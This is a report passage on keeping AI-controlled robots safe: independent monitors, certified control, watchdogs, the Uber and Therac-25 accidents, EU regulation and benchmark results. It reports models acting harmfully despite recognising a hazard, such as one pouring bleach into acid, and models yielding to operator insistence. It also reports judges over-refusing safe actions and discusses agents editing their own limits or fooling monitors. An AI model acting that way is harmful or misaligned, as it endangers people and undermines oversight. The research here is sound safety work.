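Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using its record of the woman's earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted that she would walk into the car's path. When the system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the danger and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

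In that second, the car travelled about 19 m. Afterwards, the system was designed to brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely, and otherwise to slow down gradually. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h. Police estimated that it could decelerate at 0.92 g, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 m from its speed when the system recognised the emergency. The car was then about 22 m from the point of impact. With a short delay in the brakes, it would still have hit her, but immediate full braking would have made the impact much slower.

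The car also had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but this was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

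Uber relied on the operator to act in an emergency, but she had been looking toward her phone for five of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors. It also found that disabling Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available during automated driving and allowed its own system to brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable.

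Uber had reason to worry about false alarms, since sudden braking on an empty road can cause a crash. But it tried to reduce them by making the car less sensitive, which left a distracted person to respond to the hazards the car missed.

### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues propose certified control to avoid the conflict. The AI must submit a certificate, a package of signed sensor readings that shows its action is safe, and a small monitor checks the certificate. Checking evidence can be far easier than finding it, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one.

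For a car driving through snow, the process works as follows:

1. The lidar measures the scene and signs its readings.
2. The main controller removes the readings it attributes to snowflakes.
3. It sends the monitor the proposed action, such as continuing ahead, with a selection of the remaining readings.
4. The monitor checks that every selected point is at least as far away as the car's stopping distance, that the points span the whole lane, and that the gaps between them are small enough.
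5. If every check passes, the car continues. If any check fails, the monitor blocks the action or substitutes a safer one.

Each lidar point is physical evidence that nothing blocked the light on its way there. An obstacle within the stopping distance and larger than the gaps between the selected points would have blocked the light to at least one of them. The controller can leave out readings but can't invent them, because they need the lidar's signature. The monitor doesn't need to recognise snow, because if the controller mistakes a fallen branch for snow and removes those readings, it leaves a hole and the monitor rejects the certificate.

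For the example arm, the monitor could require evidence that the next 20 cm in front of the hand are clear. Ruling out a fingertip 1.5 cm across would require points no more than 1.5 cm apart, or about 1,200 points for an area 50 cm square. The fastest scheme Jackson and colleagues timed could sign and check that many points in about 17 ms.

The researchers tested the lidar monitor on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor let the car continue through the confetti when there was enough space ahead. When they altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out the cables, the monitor rejected the controller's certificate. The monitor had 32 lines of code, while the controller had 2,162 even without machine learning. The researchers proved by hand that the monitor's code met its specification, and used an automated prover to check the geometric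 argument for rows of up to about 100 points.

These results show that a very small program can perform a useful safety check. There is weaker evidence that certified control is tolerant, because the lidar tests were demonstrations and did not measure how often the monitor stopped the car unnecessarily. A bug in the controller can also cause a false alarm, since the monitor blocks even a safe action if the controller fails to produce a good certificate.

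The trusted base still includes the monitor, the sensors, the low-level controller and the actuators. Signed but false lidar readings could therefore lead the monitor to approve a dangerous action. The lidar check also misses objects narrower or shorter than the permitted gaps and can't tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size. The scale car's lidar readings were unsigned, so a malicious controller could also have invented them.

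In a separate test, the monitor received signed, timestamped road images and the controller's estimate of where the lane lines were. It caught four malicious controllers, which proposed false lane lines, altered the image or its timestamp, sent old images or sent nothing. However, it accepted images up to 0.8 s old. In another experiment, the lane check took about 0.18 s, during which the example arm's hand could travel 18 cm. Lane markings are also weaker evidence than lidar distances, because their meaning is a social convention. The monitor rejected some correct lane-line estimates because the paint had faded.

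A lidar certificate would have avoided one of the failures in Tempe, because the monitor wouldn't have needed to classify the woman as a vehicle or a bicycle. But the certificate covers only obstacles already in the lane, and Uber's system did not place her even partly in the car's path until 1.5 s before impact. To stop earlier, the car would still have needed to predict her movement.

Another problem with applying certified control to a VLA is that Jackson and colleagues assume a logical argument can justify the controller's design, whereas a VLA turns images directly into movements and provides no such argument. A separate program, which wouldn't have to be trusted, could assemble the certificate after the VLA proposes a movement. But if the program often failed to find evidence for safe movements, the arm would keep stopping.

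### Separate gates for plans and motions

Some unsafe decisions are easier to catch in a plan than in a single movement. If a language model decides to put a hot pan on a wooden table, every movement may be slow and free of collisions. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes two gates for robots that use foundation models, which are large models trained for many purposes. A decision gate checks the plan and can reject it or ask the user for clarification. An action gate checks each motor command and can change it just before the robot carries it out.

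The two gates can interfere with each other if each applies its strictest rule. Suppose a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child enters the room. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan, and the robot would freeze with the pan in its hand. Kim and colleagues propose that the decision gate let the robot continue if the action gate can keep it far enough from the child. In their example, the action gate increases the minimum distance from 0.3 m to 1 m, slows the robot and directs it to a more distant counter. This is a sensible way to avoid an unnecessary stop, but they argue for the architecture without measuring its performance.

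Most gates for plans check whether the steps make sense, which is only partly a matter of safety. *SAGE* (2026) uses symbolic rules to check a language model's plan for a household robot. If the plan has the robot take a potato from the fridge before opening the door, the gate rejects that step, and the model rewrites only the failed part of the plan. The check does not call the language model, so it is fast enough to run on the robot's own computer.

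*MetaAct* (2026) builds its gate from the agent's experience. A language model describes a mistake by filling in a form, ordinary software turns the form into a rule, and the system tests the rule by replaying earlier attempts. The model can choose only from six kinds of rule, such as blocking an action that has just had no effect, so it can't write arbitrary code into the gate. These rules can prevent wasted effort, but learning from failure is a poor way to find rules that prevent injury, because someone may have to be hurt before the system learns the rule.

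*PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a software framework for robots and agents that combines several checks. The agent submits a structured task and can't send raw commands to the hardware. The system first checks that the chosen model, sensors and robot are compatible and that the agent has permission to use the requested tools. During the task, a component called SafetyGuard checks every command for invalid numbers, excessive speed and positions outside the permitted workspace. It can reject the command, bring it within limits or stop the robot. If the policy's software stops sending regular signals that it is running, the system ends the task. The robot's own limits and emergency stop remain active throughout.

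Liu and colleagues describe tests on real robots in which they submitted incompatible configurations, sent unsafe commands and timed emergency stops, but they report no numerical results. In simulation, the framework raised task success by 0.4 to 9.2 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. These gains came from detecting failed tasks and trying again, so they don't show how well the safety gates work.

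*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) adds human approval to the checks that an agent's action may have to pass. Approval could suit a laboratory agent that requests to start a pump, but it is impractical for an arm that makes 10 decisions a second. A person could approve the arm's plan to hand over a wrench, but an automatic gate would have to check each movement.

A second foundation model can check plans faster than a person, but it may make the same mistakes as the model it supervises. Kim and colleagues warn that models from different developers can share training data and design choices. If both models had learned from similar images, both might mistake a worker's sleeve for a rag, and the second might approve the first model's plan to grab it.

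## What makes a safeguard independent of the AI

A safeguard is independent of the AI if it still works when the policy's computer has frozen, or when an attacker controls that computer and sends the most dangerous commands possible. A gate that runs on the same computer fails this test because it stops working when the computer crashes. Feng and colleagues call for hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands, to back up the training that makes models behave safely. The test is more useful than asking whether a safeguard is "hardware-level", a loose term because every program runs on hardware and most modern safety devices contain software.

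For the example arm, this comes down to five conditions:

| Condition | How the arm could fail it | How the arm could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate processing | The speed check runs on the policy's computer | A second computer checks the speed |
| Separate power to the actuator | The checker can only ask the motor drive to stop | The checker can cut the motors' power itself |
| Separate sensing | The checker and motor control share one joint sensor | The checker has its own joint sensor |
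| Settings the agent cannot write | The speed limit is in a file the agent can edit | Changing the limit requires a physical key |
| Safe default when signals vanish | The arm stops only when a stop signal arrives | The arm runs only while a run signal arrives |

A motor too weak to injure anyone meets all five conditions without any electronics, while a software clamp on the policy's computer usually meets none. Many safeguards meet only some of the conditions, and missing one can make the others useless. A second computer with its own sensor may correctly measure the hand's speed as 2 m/s, but that doesn't help if it can only stop the arm by sending a request that the motor drive ignores.

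The condition about settings matters more now that agents write code and call tools. A conventional control program couldn't rewrite its own speed limit, but an agent might edit the limit because it slows the task down. Telling the agent not to edit the file therefore isn't enough.

### Watchdogs and safety controllers

A watchdog timer is a countdown that a program has to keep restarting. If the program hangs, the countdown reaches zero and the watchdog resets the processor or cuts the power. *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System* (Wen and Tan, 2026) describes a prototype for autonomous vehicles in which the software restarts its watchdogs every millisecond. If the restarts stop, the watchdogs run out after 50 ms, during which the example arm's hand would travel 5 cm.

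A watchdog can show that a program is running, but not that its output makes sense. A policy that reached for the worker's sleeve ten times a second would still restart its watchdog on time. The watchdog also has to be independent of what it supervises. One of Wen and Tan's two watchdogs is a hardware timer, but the other is a software counter on the processor it supervises. A fault that stops that processor's timer signals would also stop the counter. Wen and Tan would use separate hardware in a finished product.

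A safety controller is a small computer that runs only safety functions. It reads inputs such as door switches and speed sensors, and it can cut power to the motors. Its program is short and rarely changes, so engineers can test it thoroughly.

The controller often cuts the power through relays, which are switches moved by an electromagnet. After many operations, a relay's contacts can weld together, and the power then stays on even when the controller signals the relay to open. A safety relay therefore contains two relays in series, so either can break the circuit. It also checks that both have opened before it allows a restart. If one welds shut, the other still stops the arm, which stays off until someone replaces the faulty part.

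### Two channels that check each other

A two-channel circuit can duplicate the whole route from sensor to power switch. Each path separately determines whether to stop the machine, and either can stop it alone. The paths also have to check each other, because otherwise one could fail unnoticed and the machine could run for months with only one working path.

Wen and Tan put their two channels on different kinds of processor within one chip. Each reads the emergency stop button through its own contacts. Every 5 ms, each channel sends the other a 32-bit message with four parts:

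- a counter, which exposes repeated or missing messages
- a pattern that changes with the counter, which helps to expose frozen data
- status flags, which show whether the channel is healthy and whether it has requested a stop
- a checksum, which exposes corrupted data

A channel goes into an error state if it stops receiving messages or if the channels disagree for 30 ms. A channel that loses power can't send a stop request, so the motor circuit must also stop the motor whenever it loses the continuous "healthy" signal from any channel.

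Similar checks let safety messages share an ordinary network with camera images and the policy's commands. The designers assume that the network may lose, delay, repeat or corrupt any message, so they put all the checks in the devices at each end. In Wen and Tan's format, a random message would have a one in 256 chance of passing the checksum and the same chance of matching the pattern, so about one in 65,000 would pass both. If the policy's software flooded the network, safety messages would arrive late and the arm would stop, which would interrupt work without endangering the worker. Stopping deliberate forgery would also require a secret key.

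Wen and Tan conclude that their design reaches performance level d, but the evidence has gaps. They acknowledge that the two channels can't detect a fault that affects both in the same way, such as a disturbance in their shared power supply. The design scores 80 points for measures against common causes, above the standard's minimum of 65. But 25 of those points are for protection against electromagnetic interference, which they didn't test on the prototype, and without them the score would be 55. The prototype also switches indicator lamps instead of motor power, so it shows that two channels can reach separate decisions but not that they can stop a machine.

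### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer in which a single computer both ran the treatment and performed most of the safety checks. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, installed eleven in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

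The machine had two modes. For shallow tumours, it aimed electrons at the patient, and magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours, it fired a beam with about 100 times the current at a target to produce X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter evened out and greatly weakened. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. In *Medical Devices*, Leveson identifies the basic hazard of this design: if the turntable is in the wrong position, the patient receives the powerful beam without the filter.

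An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied more on software, which one programmer had written over several years. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the number.

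| Date | Place | Outcome for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | Severe radiation burns |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | Serious hip injury; died of cancer that year |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Chronic skin ulcer; survived after surgery |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Paralysis; died of the overdose after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Brain injury; died of the overdose after three weeks |
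| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | Died of complications from the overdose |

The cause is clearest for the two accidents in Tyler:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons.
2. The software loaded the settings for the powerful X-ray beam and began to adjust the magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
3. The operator noticed her mistake and quickly changed "x" to "e".
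4. One part of the software moved the turntable to the electron position, but the part that controlled the beam missed the change and kept the X-ray settings.
5. The software didn't compare the two. The screen showed "beam ready", and the operator turned the beam on.

The first Tyler patient should have received 180 rads, an older unit of radiation dose. Later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The machine's dose sensors couldn't measure such an intense beam and gave a reading far below the prescribed dose. The machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals didn't explain. Pauses were common and had always been harmless, so the operator pressed the key to proceed. The patient was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. The operator could neither see nor hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged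 and the intercom was broken.

AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine, couldn't reproduce the malfunction, and suggested an electrical fault in the building. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could trigger the malfunction at will. Leveson and Turner explain that it appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly, as an experienced operator would.

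The best evidence for hardware interlocks comes from the Therac-20, which contained the same software error that killed two people on the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 used for teaching blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers up to three times a week whenever new students arrived. Frank Borger, a physicist there, traced the failures to the students' unusual ways of editing data. Each time, the machine's independent circuits had kept the beam from turning on.

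*Therac-25* traces the last overdose to a second bug. The software skipped its check of the turntable whenever a counter passed 255 and returned to zero, and the operator happened to press a button at that moment. Fixing the Tyler bug would not have prevented this overdose. *Anders Engman*, an account of the accident, describes a patient who was due to receive 79 rads after two small doses for imaging. He later died of complications from the overdose, according to Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015).

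The US regulator, the FDA, then declared AECL's planned software corrections insufficient and demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that measures the radiation and shuts off the beam after a single pulse if the level is unsafe. The circuit doesn't need to identify the bug or broken part that caused the pulse. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on software alone, since poor engineering practice and AECL's slow response to reports also contributed. But they are firm that engineers shouldn't remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. Three decades later, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software still often replaced hardware backups or controlled those that remained.

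### When the safeguard has to recognise people

A safeguard can meet all five conditions and still be too crude for the job. A pressure mat registers weight, and a simple lidar monitor registers that something is close, but neither can distinguish a person from a pallet. If someone parks a trolley on the example arm's mat, the arm slows to 0.14 m/s until the trolley is gone. Workers who face this all day have a strong motive to disable the mat. A camera with a learned model could let the arm work at full speed beside a trolley and slow down only for people.

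The main objection is that nobody can write a complete specification for such a model. A speed limit is a number, and engineers can test a monitor just below and just above it. There is no comparable definition of every image that contains a person, who may be crouching behind a pallet or have only one hand in view. Engineers therefore have to rely on testing with samples, and the amount of testing needed for a safety function is enormous. To show with 95% confidence that a detector fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, the weak end of performance level d, they would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure:

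(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3,000,000 hours

A thousand robot arms, each working 2,000 hours a year, would take 18 months to collect 3 million hours of operation. The result would hold only for similar workplaces, and retraining the model could invalidate it.

The detector and the policy can also fail for the same reasons. Separate cameras and processors remove some of these reasons, but two models trained on similar images can still make the same mistakes.

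A person detector that can only slow or stop the robot arm doesn't weaken the other safeguards when it misses someone. But if the detector can switch another safeguard off, a missed person may have no protection, so the detector becomes part of the trusted base.

### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

Halos for Robotics, which the chipmaker NVIDIA launched in June 2026, combines AI computing and safety monitoring on one platform. NVIDIA describes a computer module that runs AI models on its main processors and includes a "safety island" that is physically isolated from those processors, with its own power, clocks and connections. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building the platform into its system for detecting people.

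One of NVIDIA's example designs uses cameras mounted in the building to supervise a self-driving forklift as it loads a trailer. The forklift's own sensors can mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. The Halos design works as follows:

1. AI models find people and vehicles in the camera images and track them.
2. A monitor looks for conditions that make the models unreliable, such as a blocked camera or unfamiliar lighting.
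3. Another program combines the results from several cameras and discards any that are too old.
4. A simple program on the safety island decides what the forklift may do.
5. If the forklift is inside the trailer and the loading area is empty, the program temporarily switches off the forklift's onboard safety system. When a person enters or the monitor raises an alarm, it switches the system back on.

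The design meets some of the five conditions. The building's cameras are separate from the forklift's sensors, and the final decision runs on separate circuits. Bad camera conditions restore the onboard protection, which is a sensible default. But the safety island relies on AI models on the main processors to detect people. If the models miss a worker in a clear, ordinary image, the monitor may not detect a fault, and the island will carry out the wrong decision even though it is working correctly.

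If a worker enters the loading area once an hour and the models miss one entry in 10,000, the forklift would run near a person without its onboard protection once every 10,000 hours. That rate is at the very bottom of performance level a. To reach level d, the models would have to miss no more than one entry in a million. NVIDIA's announcement gives no miss rate. It reports that the certification company TÜV Rheinland inspected the safety concept, which is weaker evidence than a measured failure rate in working warehouses.

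NVIDIA offers tools that let a developer's AI agent build and run one of these safety systems from a single prompt. That may be convenient for a trial, but in a working warehouse no agent should be able to change the rules for switching protection off.

NVIDIA also runs an accredited laboratory that checks whether customers have integrated Halos correctly, although an outside body such as TÜV Rheinland issues the final certificate. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (2026) calls the certification "a platform play", comparable to the "Intel Inside" stickers on computers. A shared platform could save small robot makers a lot of work, but it could also spread an undiscovered flaw to every robot that uses it.

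### How current rules treat learned safety components

International guidance permits AI inside a safety function but doesn't yet provide a settled way to prove that the AI is safe enough. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, covers three cases: AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), this technical report is meant to make developers aware of AI's properties, risks and limits.

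Its successor, TS 22440, goes further by setting requirements for the same three cases, according to DIN's description of Part 1. NVIDIA still called the specification "upcoming" in June 2026, and ISO/IEC reports that voting on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed only in April.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that there is no transition period, so machines placed on the market from that day must comply. The regulation requires an independent assessment of certain safety systems that use machine learning. IBF Solutions notes that a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products, must carry out this assessment. Industry associations asked to delay this requirement by at least 24 months, and ETUC, the European trade union confederation,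 opposed the delay.

The rules cover systems with "self-evolving behaviour", but SiliconANGLE points out that the regulation doesn't clearly define what this requires. It is unclear whether a person detector trained on images during the factory's first month and not changed since would count. This ambiguity is awkward because most models in robots stop learning before they are sold.

The EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation could both have applied to the same machine. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, moves the detailed requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must write these requirements in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment didn't include the delay that industry had requested. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the change for machinery as a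 late addition that remained contentious for a long time. A separate proposal, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026), would amend the Machinery Regulation again, on digitalisation and common specifications.

The amendment also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. An AI system performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only for convenience or better performance don't qualify. A detector that slows the arm near people would therefore meet the definition, but the policy that chooses a wrench for the worker would not. The Halos forklift is harder to classify, because the purpose of switching off its onboard protection is to load trailers faster. Since switching it off by mistake removes a worker's protection, it would be reasonable to treat the whole detection system as performing a safety function.

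From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, manufacturers will have to show that learned safety components meet the regulation's general safety requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reported in August that no harmonised standards for AI were yet available under the regulation. In the meantime, manufacturers may use suitable standards written for the AI Act. Where no suitable standard exists, a manufacturer and its notified body will have to agree on how often a component may fail to detect a person.

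## Dangers that force and speed limits cannot detect

Even with a perfect person detector, the example arm could pour bleach into a bucket of acid. This is a semantic hazard, an action that is dangerous because of what things are or mean, even if every motion is slow and gentle. Other examples are handing a child a knife, laying a towel on a heater and giving someone the wrong medicine. Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes the commonsense constraints involved as "innumerable". This is the main difficulty, because an engineer cannot write down everything a sensible adult knows about a kitchen the way they can write down a speed limit.

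### A gentle pour that passes every check

Suppose the worker asks the arm to empty some leftover bottles into a waste bucket. One bottle contains bleach, and the bucket already contains an acidic limescale remover. Together they release chlorine, a poisonous gas. The arm moves the bottle at 0.1 m/s, and the worker is standing 2 m away.

| Safeguard | What it checks | Why the pour passes |
|---|---|---|
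| Signed sensor readings | Whether the images are genuine and recent | They are |
| Comparison between sensors | Whether the readings agree | The camera and joint sensors agree on where the bottle is |
| Actuator limits | Force, speed and energy | The arm has 0.05 J of kinetic energy, far below the 1.6 J a chest can absorb |
| Barrier filter | Whether the arm can stop before it reaches a person | It needs about 1 cm and has 2 m |
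| Certified control | Whether the space ahead is clear | It is clear |
| Separate safety controller | Speed and stop signals, on its own computer | The speed is low, and nobody has asked for a stop |

Stricter settings wouldn't help, because none of these safeguards measures what is in the bottle. At a tenth of the speed, the arm would produce the same gas slightly later. A gas detector could raise an alarm, but only once the reaction had started. In the towel example, the fire might start ten minutes after the arm had finished moving. A gate that checks plans could block the pour, but only if it had information about what is in both containers and how the contents react with each other.

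Rules based on safety standards have the same gap. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark for language models that direct humanoid robots, uses five safety rules with numerical thresholds. It leaves other rules, such as not handing over a tool blade-first, for future study.

### Model judgement or external checks

One position is that safety must come mainly from the model's understanding of the scene. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), the engineer George Pappas points out that pouring hot water into a mug is fine but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. The motion can be identical, so only a system that recognises the hand can tell the difference. There is some evidence that training improves this judgement. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) trained a model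 on 200 examples of reasoning about a robot's physical limits. It then broke such limits less often than any of the major models they tested.

Others hold that learned judgement can't support a safety claim. Kim and colleagues accept that a physical filter can't infer that handing over a knife is dangerous, but they object that training alone leaves nothing to stop a wrong decision from reaching the motors. They also argue that real-world data rarely include catastrophic failures, so training covers the worst cases least. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, adds that testing a model doesn't certify the whole system or settle what a robot may do at a particular site.

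The two sides partly agree. Pappas and his co-authors also want written rules and checks at several stages, and an external check on the pour would have to recognise bleach, which usually takes another learned model. They disagree over whether a robot may act when the only evidence that an action is safe is a learned model's judgement. A force limit can still protect the worker if the model misjudges a distance, but there may be no second safeguard if it misses the bleach. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, which are individually imperfect but together help prevent accidents, though the physical safeguards offer no protection against the bleach.

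Anyone who rejects learned judgement must therefore keep the robot away from such bottles or find a check that doesn't need judgement. Such a check is realistic where people can list the dangers. A workshop with 20 labelled liquids has 190 possible pairs, and a chemist could check them all. Nobody could list every danger in a family home, so a general-purpose household robot will have to rely partly on its model's judgement, whether or not that judgement is good enough.

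### Recognising a danger and acting on it

*SafeAgentBench* (2024), an early test of how language models plan tasks in a simulated environment, found that they struggled to reject hazardous tasks and that better models were hardly any safer.

Jindal and colleagues' benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, is part of a Google DeepMind series on physical common sense. It draws on hospital injury reports and robot safety standards, and the models only answer questions. In 319 written scenarios, the leading models of September 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) identified the most likely injury 92% of the time on average. The best score for judging how a proposed action would change the risk was only 74%. Models recognised risks less accurately in the benchmark's 287 videos than in text. In another test, with 164 images, models had to point to objects a robot could handle within a stated limit, such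 as a maximum load. They broke the limit in 39% to 75% of cases.

The series now also covers decisions about actions. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe tool calls, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when uncertain. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's newer planner outperformed other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. But Google DeepMind cautions that its models' ability to stop work when people approach is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

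Three studies from late 2026 tested current models controlling robot arms. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 91 hazardous household scenes in a simulator, such as one where the robot must close a microwave while a cat sits in the door's path. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models eleven harmless-sounding instructions in hazardous scenes and compared their chat answers with their actions through a simulated arm. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks on a real arm with silicone knives and other safe props. The table shows how often models did something harmful without added safeguards.

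| Model | Chang and colleagues, simulation | Alt, simulation | Zhu and colleagues, simulation | Zhu and colleagues, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 39% | 10% or less | 11% | 2 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24% | Not tested | 9% | 2 of 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 26% | 11% to 31% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Luna | 63% | Not tested | 61% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 70% | 80% | Not tested | Not tested |
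| Grok 4.7 | 47% | Not tested | Not tested | 10 of 13 |

The same model can score very differently on different tests. In Chang and colleagues' hazardous scenes, the only safe response is to refuse, while many of Zhu and colleagues' tasks have a safe solution, such as carrying a drink around a laptop instead of over it. Zhu and colleagues also set the models to reason for longer, and they counted risky movements as harm even if nothing was damaged.

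Models often recognise a danger when asked about it but not while acting. Chang and colleagues tested twelve general-purpose models. Ten judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions risky, but only two refused more than 70% of the time when controlling a robot arm. In about half of the harmful cases, the model's written comments never mentioned the victim or the hazard.

Poisoning was the worst category, with harm in 61% of cases and refusals in 7%. Placing a closed medicine bottle within a baby's reach is easy and looks harmless. Claude Fable 5.2 once placed medicine beside a baby while "staying clear of the baby", so it guarded against collision, not poisoning. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) almost never refused. When Chang and colleagues trained π0.5 on hazard-free tasks, its harm rate rose from 19% to 35%, because it had become better at following instructions.

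Alt found that unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm. The increase occurred only in the three models with public weights. Better hazard recognition wouldn't have prevented the unsafe action in one simulation, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash predicted that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine, poured it anyway and mentioned the gas in its report.

### Can a second model catch the mistake?

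Zhu and colleagues added three gates run by a fast model that scores safety from 0 to 1. The first checks the instruction against the camera images, and the second checks each proposed action. The third pauses the robot just before it opens its gripper or pours, and lets it continue only if the score is above 0.3. In the bleach example, the third gate would run at the right moment, but it could miss the danger if neither the images nor the recent history showed what was in the bucket.

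With these safeguards, GPT-6 Astra's harm rate fell from 11% to zero in 276 simulated runs. Four models also caused no harm in 13 real-arm runs each. Tasks took only 1.7% longer for the two models that Zhu and colleagues timed. But the planning models also received 13 written safety rules that they hadn't had before, so the improvement wasn't due to the gates alone. In simulation, the first gate blocked only about half of the unsafe instructions, and the planning models refused the rest.

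These results are encouraging but fall far short of supporting a safety claim. Suppose a robot meets a semantic hazard once every 100 hours. To reach the least strict end of performance level d, which is one dangerous failure per million hours, it could mishandle at most one hazard in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 varied hazardous scenes without a failure. Zero failures in the 276 simulated runs, even if all the runs were independent, would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, the robot would fail dangerously once every 10,000 hours, which is the bottom of level a. Thirteen harmless runs on a real arm cannot rule out a harm rate of one in five.

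Learned checks can also block useful work. *WAtcher* (2026) tested ten models as judges of whether a robot's proposed action was safe. In one set of questions, the robot made the same knife cut each time, and only the position of a person's hand changed. Eight judges flagged every dangerous cut, but seven of them also flagged at least 86% of the safe ones because they were reacting to the knife regardless of where the hand was.

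Zhu and colleagues found similar caution on the real arm. The four models that caused no harm with the added safeguards each completed 11 of the 13 tasks safely. They didn't complete the two tasks most like the example arm's job, which were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and placing a small knife near a person's hand.

### Lists, confirmations and safer tools

**Forbidden objects and zones.** A ban works best when the robot doesn't have to recognise the object. In Alt's laboratory scenes, each vessel has a tracking number linked to a record of its contents, and Alt suggests a monitor that checks each pour against these records. For the example arm, ordinary software could read tags on the bottle and bucket, then look up the pair in the chemist's list. It would have to block anything untagged, so workers would need to label every container. They would also need to update the bucket's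 record after each pour. If someone refilled a water bottle with bleach, the tag would be wrong and the software would allow the pour. Zones are simpler but less precise. A rule that keeps fabric at least 50 cm from the heater prevents the fire, but also stops the robot from hanging towels on a drying rack beside the heater.

**Confirmation by a person.** A worker asked to confirm every action would spend five minutes of every hour answering, assuming 60 handovers an hour and 5 s per question. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) instead sorts an agent's proposed tool calls into those to carry out, those to ask a person about and those to refuse. A call goes to a person if, for example, it would have a serious, irreversible effect or lacks safety-critical information, such as the dose in a request to give someone medicine.

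Confirmation helps only if the person understands the danger. Alt had a simulated operator insist whenever a model declined, without adding any information about the hazard. When the models were controlling the robot, they gave in in 22% of these cases, usually after the first reassurance. The two GPT models never gave in, but they left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished, partly because they stopped to ask questions. Alt proposes that only certain people should be allowed to override a refusal, and that they should have to explicitly acknowledge the specific hazard. "Yes, I know this bucket contains acid" is much better evidence that the person understands the danger than "go ahead", and it takes only a few seconds longer to say.

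Tools with their own interlocks can prevent some harms that a robot's force and speed limits cannot detect. A heater that switches off when it overheats can prevent a fire whether a robot or a person covered it with a towel. A pill dispenser that releases one tablet a night can prevent an overdose without recognising the patient. In one of Zhu and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 4 Argon put several pills in a cup although the user was allowed only one. A dispenser would have prevented this if the robot had no other source of pills. But a carer who dropped the tablet would have to wait until the next night or find the key to the dispenser, and a dispenser filled incorrectly would still release the wrong medicine. Each device also covers only its own hazard, so the heater's cut-out would not prevent a fire if the robot laid the towel over a candle.

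## Emergency stops and how quickly they work

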